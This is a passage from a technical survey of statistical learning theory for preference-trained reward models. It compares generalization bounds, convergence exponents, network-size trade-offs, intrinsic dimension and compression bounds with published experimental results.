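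Uniform convergence has the worst exponent but gives the smallest bound on excess error, because its version for linear rewards depends on the length of the weight vector rather than the number of features. With LB = 1, this bound stays below even the large-sample figure of √(d/n) until there are about 262,000 comparisons. The advantage shrinks if the scores need a wider range, and with LB = 5 the bound allows 40 points of excess error at 64,000 comparisons.

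### Bounds on ordering accuracy

Pukdee and colleagues bound accuracy more directly. They define it as the share of pairs that the learned scores put in the same order as the true scores. Noisy labels don't affect this measure, so its maximum is 100%.

A model can get the order of a pair wrong only if its error in the reward gap is at least as large as the true gap, which they call the margin. They bound the average squared error by Comp/λ, ignoring constants. Comp is a Rademacher complexity term, typically of order 1/√n, and λ is the connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test set. More exactly, for any two reward functions in the class, λ compares how much they disagree on the training pairs with how much they disagree on the test distribution, and takes the smallest such ratio. For items with separate scores, it reduces to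 a quantity in Shah and colleagues' bounds. The accuracy guarantee is then

ordering accuracy ≥ P(margin ≥ k) − D·Comp / (k²·λ) for every k > 0,

where D is a constant. A small k includes more pairs in the first term but makes the second term larger.

The exponent therefore depends on how many pairs have small margins. If every margin is above some fixed value, the guaranteed ordering error falls as n^(−1/2). If the share of pairs with a margin below k is proportional to k, the guaranteed error falls only as n^(−1/6), even with the best choice of k.

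This rate for the ordering error is close to the lowest exponents estimated for the Reddit study, but the two describe different quantities. Misordering close pairs reduces accuracy on human labels only slightly, so under the same assumptions the excess error falls faster, as n^(−1/3). The ordering-error rate is also slow partly because Comp is bounded using uniform convergence. With a localised bound of order 1/n, the ordering error would fall as n^(−1/3) and the excess error as n^(−2/3).

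Pukdee and colleagues also measured margins and connectivity on real data. They trained linear heads on frozen embeddings (internal states) from Llama 3.1 8B, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets. They tested all the heads on UltraFeedback pairs, with labels from a stronger reward model.

| Training data | Average margin of the learned scores | Connectivity to the test set | Accuracy |
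|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| SHP (votes on Reddit) | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

Connectivity helps explain why accuracy was higher on the Reddit votes than on the two datasets with many safety comparisons, even though the Reddit votes had a smaller margin. It doesn't explain everything, since Anthropic's data had a larger margin and higher connectivity than PKU-SafeRLHF but slightly lower accuracy, though that difference is within sampling error. The connectivity values are also too small for a useful guarantee, because dividing by them multiplies the error term by between 660 and about 12,000.

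### More informative comparisons

Developers can change the margin and connectivity by choosing which responses to compare. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies datasets in which a language model writes N responses, an annotator picks the best, and that response is paired with another from the same group. The paper proves, for a simplified version in which the second response is drawn independently, that the margin grows in proportion to N while connectivity can shrink exponentially. A large N produces clear comparisons, but nearly all of them involve a top response, so the model learns less about the order of the others.

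In synthetic experiments where each comparison picked the best of N responses, a larger N gave better accuracy on small datasets, but with 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 was up to 10 points more accurate than N = 8. This reversal didn't appear with linear heads trained on frozen Llama embeddings, though the benefit of a large N still shrank as the data grew. A head trained on 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 with N = 2, a fourfold difference in data that a theorem based only on n and d can't predict.

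### Testing the exponent of 1/2

A reward head on frozen embeddings is the fairest test of the fixed-feature theory, because the number of trained weights is exactly d. Pukdee and colleagues plot learning curves for such heads in the best-of-N experiment but do not fit an exponent. Their labels always favor the response that a stronger reward model scores higher, whereas the theorem requires random labels drawn from Bradley–Terry probabilities. A linear head may also be unable to reproduce the stronger model's scores exactly, which would leave some approximation error.

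The synthetic experiments in the earlier paper are closer to the theory's assumptions in one respect, since the labels follow a known Bradley–Terry model and the model class contains the true reward function. However, the reward model is a small neural network rather than a linear head. The table gives the network's average error in predicted probabilities and the error it would have if it fell with an exponent of 1/2 from the measured value at 512 comparisons.

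| Comparisons | Measured error, in percentage points | With an exponent of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 2,048 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| 8,192 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 32,768 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 131,072 | 2.8 | 0.4 |

At an exponent of 1/2, the error would halve each time the data quadrupled, but the measured error never fell by more than a third. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because their upper bounds on the error are far above the measured error at 512 comparisons.

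At the end of the curve, the training procedure probably limited the network more than the number of comparisons did. The experiment has only 16 prompts and 16 responses, so there are 256 scores to learn. By the large-sample formula, fitting each score separately with 131,072 comparisons would give an error below two points, but the network's error was 2.8 points.

A cleaner test would use a true reward that is linear in the frozen embeddings and sample the labels from its Bradley–Terry probabilities. The noise ceiling would then be known and the approximation error would be zero, so the learning curve would measure only estimation error.

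## What rates do bounds for neural reward models give?

The accuracy exponent of 1/2 applies when a reward model only has to learn weights for features it already has. Developers usually train the whole network, so the model has to learn the reward function itself. Bounds for this case assume the true reward is smooth, and their exponents shrink as the number of input dimensions grows. With a moderately smooth reward, the best possible accuracy exponent is 1/12 for ten dimensions and about 1/4,100 for 4,096 dimensions, the width of the internal state in Llama 3.1 8B.

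### Smoothness and the curse of dimension

Suppose each input is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, or equivalently a point in a d-dimensional cube. For β up to 1, a reward function is Hölder smooth with parameter β if the rewards of any two inputs differ by at most c·(distance)^β, for some constant c. When β = 1, the difference in reward is at most proportional to the distance. For larger β, the function's derivatives up to order ⌊β⌋ (β rounded down) must also be bounded, and those of order ⌊β⌋ must satisfy a similar condition with exponent β − ⌊β⌋. A larger β means a smoother function, which is easier to learn.

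Smoothness helps because a comparison at one point also gives information about the reward nearby. We can therefore divide the cube into small boxes with sides of length h and estimate one reward per box. But even with sides of length 1/2, there are 1,024 boxes when d = 10 and about 10^1,233 when d = 4,096, which is too many for any dataset to have a comparison in each. Statisticians call this problem the curse of dimensionality.

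The best possible rate comes from choosing h well. With n comparisons, each box gets about n·h^d of them, so label noise adds a squared error of order 1/(n·h^d). Variation of the reward within a box adds order h^(2β). The two are equal when h is n^(−1/(d+2β)), which gives

squared reward error of order n^(−2β/(d+2β)).

This is the classical minimax rate for smooth functions. When d is small compared with β, the exponent is close to 1, as it is for fixed features.

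### Balancing two errors

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, work out what a neural network can guarantee under these assumptions. They study fully connected networks trained by maximum likelihood, and their result covers Bradley–Terry labels as well as several other models of comparison. For any network class, they start from

excess log loss ≤ 2 × (largest gap between training and population loss in the class) + (excess log loss of the best network in the class).

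The first term, the estimation error, is of order √(D·P/n) for a network with width W, depth D and P parameters, ignoring logarithms. Since P is roughly W²·D, this is about W·D/√n, so the estimation error grows with both width and depth.

The second term is the approximation error. Luo and colleagues let the width grow in proportion to a number M₁ and the depth in proportion to M₂, again ignoring logarithms. An existing theorem about approximating smooth functions then gives an error of order (M₁·M₂)^(−2β/d). Doubling either number reduces this error equally, but doubling the width quadruples the parameter count while doubling the depth only doubles it. They therefore hold the width fixed with M₁ = 1 and increase the depth with the data, setting M₂ = n^(d/(2d+4β)). Both errors then shrink at the same rate:

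estimation error: M₂/√n = n^(−β/(d+2β)),

approximation error: M₂^(−2β/d) = n^(−β/(d+2β)).

Because the log loss is curved, this implies a bound of the same order on the squared reward error, provided coverage is good. The theorem assumes the same fixed set of responses for every prompt, with enough comparisons to link them all. This assumption suits a recommendation system with a few options better than a language model, which can write different responses for each prompt.

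### Why the exponent is half the best possible one

The exponent in this bound is β/(d+2β), half of the minimax exponent. Two steps in the proof cause the gap. The first is uniform convergence, which gives an estimation error of √(D·P/n) where a localised argument would give D·P/n. The second concerns log loss, which rises with the square of the reward error near its minimum, while the proof assumes it rises in proportion to the error. Using the square, the approximation term could be (M₁·M₂)^(−4β/d).

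Correcting both steps squares both terms. They still balance at the same network size, but the exponent doubles to 2β/(d+2β).

*Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects* (Luo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with two of the same authors, reaches that rate. It studies contests such as tennis matches, where a player's score is a fixed ability plus a smooth function of circumstances such as age. With the same formulas for width and depth as the earlier paper, it bounds the root-mean-square error of the smooth function at order n^(−β/(d+2β)). The squared error therefore has the full exponent, which matches a lower bound that Stone proved in 1982. A second term, √(m/n), accounts for estimating the separate abilities of m players. A reward model has no separate ability to learn for each response, so this term should disappear.

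The missing factor of two therefore comes from the proof, not from a weakness of neural networks. However, both results apply to the network with the highest possible likelihood, which ordinary training may not find. Luo, Fang and colleagues describe their bound as a baseline for the best achievable statistical performance.

### From reward error to regret

Luo, Ge and colleagues also bound the regret, which is the average reward lost by choosing the response with the highest score instead of the truly best one. Let e be the squared reward error. On prompts where the best response leads by at most η, a wrong choice loses at most η. On the others, a wrong choice requires an error of at least η in the learned rewards, which can happen on at most a fraction e/η² of prompts, ignoring constants. The regret is then at most about η + e/η², and choosing η to minimize this bound gives about e^(1/3).

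Clear preferences improve the result. Their margin condition says that the share of prompts on which a rival comes within t of an even split with the best response is at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)). There is no restriction when α = 0, and close calls almost vanish as α approaches 1. The regret is then of order e^(1/(3−2α)), so its exponent is

β / ((d+2β)·(3−2α)).

The factor of 3 at α = 0 is also larger than necessary. The proof assigns the maximum loss to every mistake in the second group, but the loss from a mistake can't exceed the combined errors in the rewards of the two responses. Averaging those errors gives a regret of order √e, so the factor could be 2 instead of 3. Excess error also scales as √e, as in the fixed-feature analysis.

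The table shows the exponents for β = 1, and how much each doubling of the data would lower the bound without its logarithms.

| Quantity | Exponent, d = 10 | Fall per doubling | Exponent, d = 4,096 | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared reward error, 2025 bound | 1/12 | 5.6% | 1/4,098 | 0.017% |
| Squared reward error, minimax rate | 1/6 | 10.9% | 1/2,049 | 0.034% |
| Regret, 2025 bound with α = 0 | 1/36 | 1.9% | 1/12,294 | 0.006% |
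| Excess error, from the 2025 bound | 1/24 | 2.8% | 1/8,196 | 0.008% |
| Excess error, from the minimax rate | 1/12 | 5.6% | 1/4,098 | 0.017% |

With ten dimensions, halving the regret bound takes about 69 billion (2³⁶) times as much data. With 4,096 dimensions, each doubling of the data would reduce an excess error of ten points by less than 0.002 points, even at the minimax rate. Stiennon and colleagues measured a gain of about 1.1 points per doubling.

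Logarithmic factors weaken the guarantee further at realistic sample sizes. The full bound on squared error includes a factor of (ln n)², which, with d = 10, grows faster than n^(1/12) until there are about 26 billion comparisons. Between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, the bound rises by about 28%. The true error need not rise, but at these sample sizes the theorem doesn't guarantee that more data helps.

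### Which dimension would match the measurements?

The rate formula can also run backwards, from a measured exponent to the dimension that would produce it. If the excess error has exponent a, the minimax rate implies

a = β/(d+2β), so d/β = 1/a − 2.

The next table applies this to three exponents estimated earlier for the Reddit study. The first comes from the example with 70% accuracy at 8,000 comparisons, and the other two come from the reward model with 6.7 billion parameters.

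| Assumed noise ceiling | Exponent for excess error | d/β from the minimax rate | d/β from the 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.056 | 16 | 7 |
| 80.5% | 0.14 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| 74.4% | 0.31 | 1.2 | None, since its exponent is always below 1/4 |

A reward that depended smoothly on about five numbers would thus give a learning curve like the one in the Reddit study, under one plausible ceiling. This match doesn't test the theory, because a suitable value of d/β can produce any exponent between 0 and 1/2, and a single curve gives only the one exponent needed to choose d/β. The formula can also fit a straight line, since small exponents look log-linear over three doublings.

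Taking d from the network instead gives a testable prediction, but a poor one. With 4,096 dimensions, an exponent of 0.14 would require β to be about 800, so the reward would need roughly 800 orders of bounded derivatives. The constant in the 2025 bound includes d^(⌊β⌋+1), which would then have almost 2,900 digits. More plausibly, real prompts and responses vary in far fewer than 4,096 directions. Testing that would require measuring the dimension and the smoothness separately from the learning curve.

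### Networks trained on embeddings

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proves a bound for a setup closer to practice. A frozen language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding with d coordinates, and a smaller network learns to score it. The responses can differ from prompt to prompt. Each response typically appears in only one comparison, which is too few to estimate its score separately, so the network has to infer the score from responses with similar embeddings.

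Their bound concerns a version of the excess log loss that caps very large penalties. Ignoring logarithms and constants, it is of order

n^(−(1+κ)β / ((1+κ)β+d)).

Here κ lies between 0 and 1 and describes how rarely people are nearly unanimous. The probability that a response's chance of winning is below t must be at most a constant times t^κ. (The paper writes α for κ, but this α isn't the margin parameter in the regret bound.) Sun and colleagues assume a Hölder smooth reward, which is bounded on the cube, so winning probabilities can't get arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, and the condition holds with κ = 1 if the constant is large enough. The exponent is then 2β/(2β+d), which matches the minimax exponent, and the exponent for accuracy is half of that.

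The network scores the two responses separately with the same weights, which improves the rate. An existing theorem for classifiers would treat the pair as one input with 2d coordinates. With β = 1, κ = 1 and d = 10, that theorem would give a log-loss exponent of 1/11, compared with 1/6 for the network with shared weights.

The other assumptions are harder to meet. The embedding must retain everything that determines the reward. Every weight must lie between −1 and 1, and most must be zero. With d = 10 and 64,000 comparisons, the theorem requires about 10,000 nonzero weights, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The reward head in *OR Else* has about a million parameters for only 8,000 comparisons. Sun and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect training to find the global minimum, so their theorem allows training to fall short of it. The amount allowed shrinks as the data grow.

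In their experiments, they trained reward models on 5,000 to 40,000 simulated comparisons and measured how much the chosen responses improved when each model picked the best of 500. More comparisons generally helped, but the paper doesn't fit a rate to these results, so they don't test the exponent. A rate in n and d also leaves out how responses are paired. For the same number of comparisons, pairing responses to different prompts produced better reward models than pairing responses to the same prompt, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so the simulated annotators made fewer mistakes.

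### Bounds from 2026

Newer work covers architectures closer to real reward models, though none of it gives an exponent for pairwise accuracy on human comparisons. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) bounds the excess loss of transformers, the architecture of nearly all language models. It uses offset Rademacher complexity, which has the same effect as localisation because it subtracts a penalty for functions far from the best one. The bounds reach the optimal rates up to constants and depend on the ranks and norms of the weight matrices. They apply to transformers in general and are not specialised to preference data.

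Two other papers use PAC-Bayes bounds, which penalise a learner for how far training moves it from a distribution fixed in advance. In a standard form, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √( (KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ),

where KL is the divergence between the trained distribution and the fixed one. To keep the penalty to five points at 64,000 comparisons, the KL term can be at most about 320 nats. The penalty has an exponent of 1/2 if KL stays constant, but KL may grow as the model learns more from a larger dataset. The formula therefore doesn't predict a learning curve unless we also know KL at each sample size.

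*VRM* (2026) gives a bound of this kind for a reward model with hidden variables that represent intermediate steps in a person's judgement. It bounds the share of misordered pairs directly, so there is no need to convert from log loss. *VeriBound* (2026) covers process reward models, which score each step of a solution, when they are trained on labels from formal verification tools. It reports bounds that are tight within a constant factor on six reasoning benchmarks, and convergence rates that match the measurements. However, a bound that is tight within a constant factor can still be vacuous, and labels from a verification tool don't have the disagreement found in human preferences.

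More data may not help if the model can't use it properly. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies a transformer that receives examples of a new person's choices in its input and predicts that person's other choices. The paper proves that, for binary labels, the transformer's predictions generally don't become correct even with unlimited examples. The error levels off above the minimum, as it would with any approximation error.

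### The U-shape in model size

Every bound that balances estimation and approximation error implies an ideal network size for a given amount of data. In the 2025 bound, if only the depth changes, the estimation error grows in proportion to the parameter count, and the approximation error shrinks in proportion to the parameter count raised to the power −2β/d. The table shows the result for d = 10 and β = 1, with each error scaled to 1 at the recommended size.

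| Parameters, relative to the recommended size | Estimation error | Approximation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0.06 | 1.74 | 1.80 |
| 1/4 | 0.25 | 1.32 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.76 | 4.76 |
| 16 | 16.00 | 0.57 | 16.57 |

The total is lowest somewhat below the recommended size, because setting the two errors equal gives the right rate but not the exact minimum. Past that point the bound rises steeply. With d = 4,096, doubling the network lowers the approximation error by only 0.03%, so the falling side of the U almost disappears and a smaller network gives a lower bound at nearly every size.

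Luo, Ge and colleagues looked for this shape in an experiment. They drew prompts at random from a ten-dimensional cube and gave each prompt two responses, whose rewards had opposite signs and followed a sine function of the prompt. They generated labels from the Bradley–Terry model and from a similar model with normally distributed noise. They trained networks with widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13 on 16,384 comparisons, repeating each configuration 50 times.

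Regret fell as the networks grew, then rose again. The same pattern appeared with two more complicated reward functions. In the wide, flat region between the fall and the rise, many different architectures had nearly the lowest regret, so a developer wouldn't need to know β to choose a good size. Measured regret seems much less sensitive to network size than the bound, whose total more than doubles when the size increases fourfold.

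The experiment supports the U-shape, but every network had the same amount of data, so it can't show whether regret falls with the predicted exponent or whether the best network size grows with n. It also doesn't separate estimation error from the difficulty of training very deep, plain networks, which could raise those networks' regret even with unlimited data. In a second experiment, regret rose as expected when a larger share of the labels was ambiguous, but this experiment also used a single sample size, so it couldn't show a change in exponent.

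The experiment also did not use the networks in the theorem. For 16,384 comparisons with β = 1 and d = 10, the formulas give a width of 45,600 and a depth of about 43,000, or about 90 trillion parameters. The theorem's estimation error for that network is about 15 million nats, ignoring constants and logarithms, while random guessing has a log loss of 0.69 nats. The bound is therefore vacuous, and the network sizes from the formulas are not useful in practice.

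For large d, the recommended depth and parameter count grow roughly as √n while the width stays fixed, so with eight times as much data, the recommended network is about 2.8 times as large. Reward-model developers don't follow this rule. From the smallest to the largest model in the Reddit study, the estimation term in the bound would grow about ninefold if only the width increased and about eightyfold if only the depth did, yet the larger models were more accurate.

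Luo and colleagues argue that their theory agrees with empirical scaling laws because, once the sample is large enough, estimation error becomes negligible and bigger networks do better. But with tens of thousands of comparisons and billions of parameters, the estimation term in their bound is far from negligible.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, predict a U-shape for a different reason, which would apply even with unlimited data. They split the excess log loss of a reward head into an embedding loss, from responses the embedding doesn't distinguish, and an agreement cost, from preferences that no single score can reproduce. A more detailed embedding reduces the first but can increase the second, because it reveals more cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

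In their simplest example, two-thirds of people hold each of the three preferences in such a cycle. Whether the embedding distinguishes all three responses or merges two of them, the best reward model gives them equal scores, and the excess log loss is 0.057 nats per pair. The excess is all agreement cost if the embedding distinguishes all three, and all embedding loss if it merges two.

A head on a richer embedding can ignore the added information, so with unlimited data its lowest possible loss is no higher than on the original embedding. But Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate dimension, in synthetic data and in ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. The rise in loss at higher dimensions presumably comes from limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the head.

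## Why do larger models do better when the bounds grow with size?

Many standard bounds get worse as a model gains parameters, but larger reward models usually predict people's choices better, with a few exceptions such as CompassJudger. Pretraining is the most likely explanation. A pretrained language model already represents much of what a reward model needs, so fine-tuning has to estimate far fewer quantities than the model has parameters. Since 2020, researchers have derived bounds that reflect this, some of which improve with model size. No one appears to have computed such a bound for a reward model trained on comparisons.

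### The parameter-counting bound

The simplest bounds include an estimation term of order √(p/n), where p is the number of trained parameters and n is the number of comparisons. The largest reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained had 13 billion parameters and used 64,000 comparisons, so the term is about 450, or 45,000 percentage points, and the bound is vacuous. Reducing the term to five percentage points would take 5.2 trillion comparisons.

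The term grows by 41% with each doubling of p, from 50 for the smallest model in the study to 450 for the largest. Measured accuracy also rose, by about 1.8 points per doubling.

The whole bound falls only if approximation error falls by more than the estimation term rises. At face value, that can't happen with the numbers here. Going from 6.5 to 13 billion parameters raises the estimation term by about 13,000 points, but approximation error can't fall by more than 50 points, because even random guessing has at most 50 points of excess error.

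However, the term usually has an unknown constant in front of it, and the total could fall if that constant were small enough. The gain from extra data gives a rough idea of how small. Suppose the 3.3 points gained between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons came from a drop in estimation error, with an exponent of 1/2. Then about 1.8 points of estimation error remained at 64,000 comparisons. If that figure applies to the 13-billion-parameter model, the constant is about 1/25,000.

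This version of the formula implies that larger models gain more from extra data, which we can check. The smallest model would have a ninth of the estimation error, so the same eightfold increase in data would add only 0.4 points to its accuracy. Most of the evidence is against this. Shen and colleagues found that larger models gained less from each doubling of data, and the formula Bai and colleagues fitted has the same gain at every size. Wang and colleagues did see a larger gain on objective tests for their 72-billion-parameter model than for their 7-billion-parameter model, but it was only 1.6 times as large, and this version of the formula predicts 3.2 times. Their datasets also differed in content as well as size.

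### Networks that fit random labels

Many bounds have the form

true error ≤ training error + complexity term.

A larger model can lower the training error until it fits all its training labels and the error is zero. After that, adding parameters only increases the complexity term, so the bound rises with size.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that ordinary networks reach this point easily. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, once with the original labels and once with every label replaced by a random one. The table gives their results without explicit regularisation (techniques such as weight decay that discourage complicated solutions).

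| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

The Inception network also fitted the true labels perfectly. With the same architecture, optimiser and training settings, the gap between its training and test accuracy was 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. A bound that depends only on the network class, the inputs and the number of examples has the same value in both cases, so it must allow a gap of at least 90 points even for the true labels. Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random signs, is close to its maximum for such networks.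 A reward model that fitted random preference labels perfectly would have a test accuracy of 50%, so the bound would have to allow a 50-point gap and could not guarantee better accuracy than guessing, even with real preference labels.

The results also held on a larger dataset, ImageNet, where a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on more than a million images randomly labelled with 1,000 categories, and about 90% with explicit regularisation. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation can help but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

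They also proved that a two-layer network with 2N + d parameters can fit any labels on N distinct inputs with d coordinates. A reward model scores two responses per comparison, so 64,000 comparisons need at most 128,000 scores. With 4,096-dimensional embeddings, about 260,000 parameters are enough to fit every label if no response appears in two comparisons. The smallest model in the Reddit study had 600 times as many. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, but it suggests that reward models are far larger than necessary to memorise their labels.

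Whether models actually memorise the labels depends on how they are trained. Zhang and colleagues' networks began to fit random labels only after several passes through the data, but developers often train reward models for a single pass. A bound that accounted for the number of passes could be much smaller.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why a bound that counts only the functions training can reach doesn't solve the problem. If those functions formed a simple class, the gap between training and test error would be small for random labels too, and training error on those labels would have to be high. In fact it is close to zero. A successful explanation therefore has to depend on the labels or on the particular function that training finds.

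### Where uniform convergence fails

After these results, many researchers replaced parameter counts in their bounds with properties of the trained weights, such as their distance from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that such bounds can get worse with more data. They trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with one example per update. Test error fell as m^(−0.43), where m is the number of examples, but the two bounds they calculated grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With eight times as much data, the error would fall by 59% while the bounds would at least quadruple. The bounds grew because training on more examples moved the weights further from their starting values. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

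Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a problem in which uniform convergence itself makes the bounds fail. Each input has a few coordinates that determine its label, +1 or −1, and very many that contain only noise. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one training step, which sets its weights to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The classifier is right when its score has the same sign as the true label.

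| Input | From the informative coordinates | From the noise coordinates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | About 0 | About 4, right |
| Training example | 4 | About 32 | About 36, right |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | About −32 | About −28, wrong |

The weights contain a copy of each training example's noise, which adds 32 to the score on that example and has almost no effect on new ones. If we flip the sign of the noise throughout the training set, the same classifier gets every flipped example wrong. But the noise is symmetric, so the flipped dataset was as likely as the original.

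A uniform-convergence guarantee is allowed to fail on a small fraction of possible datasets, but excluding that fraction can't remove every reversed dataset. The class therefore contains a classifier that has almost no true error but misclassifies every example in one of the remaining datasets, so the bound must be close to 100 points. This holds even if the class includes only classifiers that training could produce, all of which have tiny true error.

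They found the same behaviour in a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell which of two spheres in 1,000 dimensions a point lies on. Test error fell roughly as m^(−1/2) as the number of training examples, m, grew from 4,000 to 65,000. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified nearly all of the moved points.

These results cover particular examples, not neural networks in general. They apply to training without explicit regularisation and to two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training error and true error in both directions. Nagarajan and Kolter show that standard PAC-Bayes bounds have the same weakness in their examples. Deleting the noise weights from the linear classifier would give a good bound, but for the simplified classifier instead of the one that training produced.

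### Double descent

Estimation error can also fall as a model grows. In double descent, test error falls with size, then rises to a peak near the point where the model is just large enough to fit its training labels, and then falls again. Luo and colleagues instead found a single U-shape in their synthetic experiment.

Linear regression shows how this can happen. Suppose there are n examples, p independent, normally distributed features and label noise with variance σ². With fewer features than examples, least squares has an average estimation error of σ²·p/(n − p − 1). With more features than examples, many sets of weights fit the data exactly. If we choose the set with the smallest length, noise contributes σ²·n/(p − n − 1) to the average error. The table shows the contribution from noise for 100 examples.

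| Features | Error from label noise, as a multiple of σ² |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

Beyond the peak, the fitted noise spreads over more directions, so less of it affects any new prediction. But the smallest weights capture less of the true signal, so adding features helps only if the new features are useful enough.

All seven reward models in the Reddit study have at least 2,500 parameters per comparison, which would put them far beyond the peak. In this formula, the smallest model's error from label noise is only 0.04% of σ², so doubling its size would barely reduce that error. Double descent shows that estimation error needn't grow with model size, but this simple version doesn't explain a gain of 1.8 points per doubling. The peak also depends on the model fitting all its labels, which may not happen in a single pass over the data.

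### How much fine-tuning has to learn

Reward models differ from all these examples because they start from a pretrained language model. Pretraining sets the initial weights before the comparisons are used, so a bound only has to account for how training on the comparisons changes those weights.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how complicated that change needs to be. Normally, fine-tuning can adjust each of a model's D weights separately. They instead set

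new weights = pretrained weights + P·z,

where z is a list of d numbers and P is a fixed random matrix that turns them into D weight changes. Training adjusts only z, so the model can move in only d random directions. They repeated this with different values of d and recorded the smallest one that reached 90% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. They call this value the intrinsic dimension, and it is one way of measuring effective dimension.

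The two tasks, MRPC and QQP, resemble preference data in that each example has two texts and a yes-or-no label. The label records whether the two texts mean the same thing. MRPC has about 3,700 pairs of sentences, and QQP has about 363,000 pairs of questions. The table gives the intrinsic dimension for two families of pretrained models, measured with a version of the method that also learns a scaling factor for each layer.

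| Model | Approximate parameters | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 110 million | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 125 million | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | 207 | 774 |

In every case, the larger model needed fewer directions. Aghajanyan and colleagues found the same trend across a wider set of models, though these also differed in how their developers had pretrained them, because training models of many sizes in the same way would have been too expensive. They retrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch and tested it every 10,000 steps, and its intrinsic dimension on six tasks fell as pretraining went on. Lower intrinsic dimensions were associated with higher test accuracy and a smaller gap between training and test accuracy.

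They then derived a bound in which d replaces the parameter count:

true error ≤ training error + a constant × √(d/n).

With d = 774 and n = 64,000 comparisons, √(d/n) is 0.11, or 11 points. If we instead count all 13 billion parameters, it is 45,000 points. Since d falls as the model grows, the estimation term falls too.

The fall in d could be large enough to explain the gains from size. If estimation error is ten points, d has to fall by about a third for each doubling of model size to add 1.8 points of accuracy. In the table, d fell by between 9% and 69% per doubling, depending on the model family and task. That range includes the required value but is too wide for a prediction.

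The bound is also limited to models trained in the random subspace. Developers normally let all the weights change, and no one has proved that ordinary training stays close to such a subspace. The 90% threshold is also too loose for reward models. If full fine-tuning gives 70% accuracy, the threshold is 63%. In the Reddit study, a seven-point gain corresponds to more than six doublings of the data, so the intrinsic dimension would leave out much of the improvement that the learning curves measure. Harder tasks also had higher intrinsic dimensions, and predicting noisy preferences may be one of the harder tasks.

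### Bounds based on compressed size

The same idea works for any short description of what training changed. Suppose we can write down the trained model in C bits, using a code chosen before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √( (C·ln 2 + 2·ln C + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Relatively few models have short descriptions, so one that does is less likely to fit the training data by luck. With 64,000 comparisons and a training error of 25%, the bound on error is below the 50% expected from guessing only if the model's description is shorter than about 1.4 kilobytes.

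Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, used this formula to compute the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models. To keep descriptions short, they trained GPT-2 models in a random subspace of low-rank weight changes (a method they call SubLoRA) and rounded the trained parameters to a few possible values. They measured loss in bits per token, where guessing at random gives a loss of 15.62.

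| Parameters | Bound on loss, in bits | Bound on error in predicting the next token |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 12.12 | 96.4% |
| 354 million | 11.96 | 96.0% |
| 458 million | 11.95 | 96.7% |
| 773 million | 12.10 | 96.2% |
| 849 million | 12.01 | 96.5% |

They conclude that larger models have better bounds, but the evidence is weak. The bounds on loss are slightly lower for the four larger models than for the smallest, with no steady trend among the four. The smallest model also had the most thorough search for good settings, so the true advantage of size may be greater. In a wider comparison of model sizes, smaller models consistently had better bounds on classification error, which matters here because pairwise accuracy is a form of classification accuracy. The models were also compressed so severely that they often wrote ungrammatical text.

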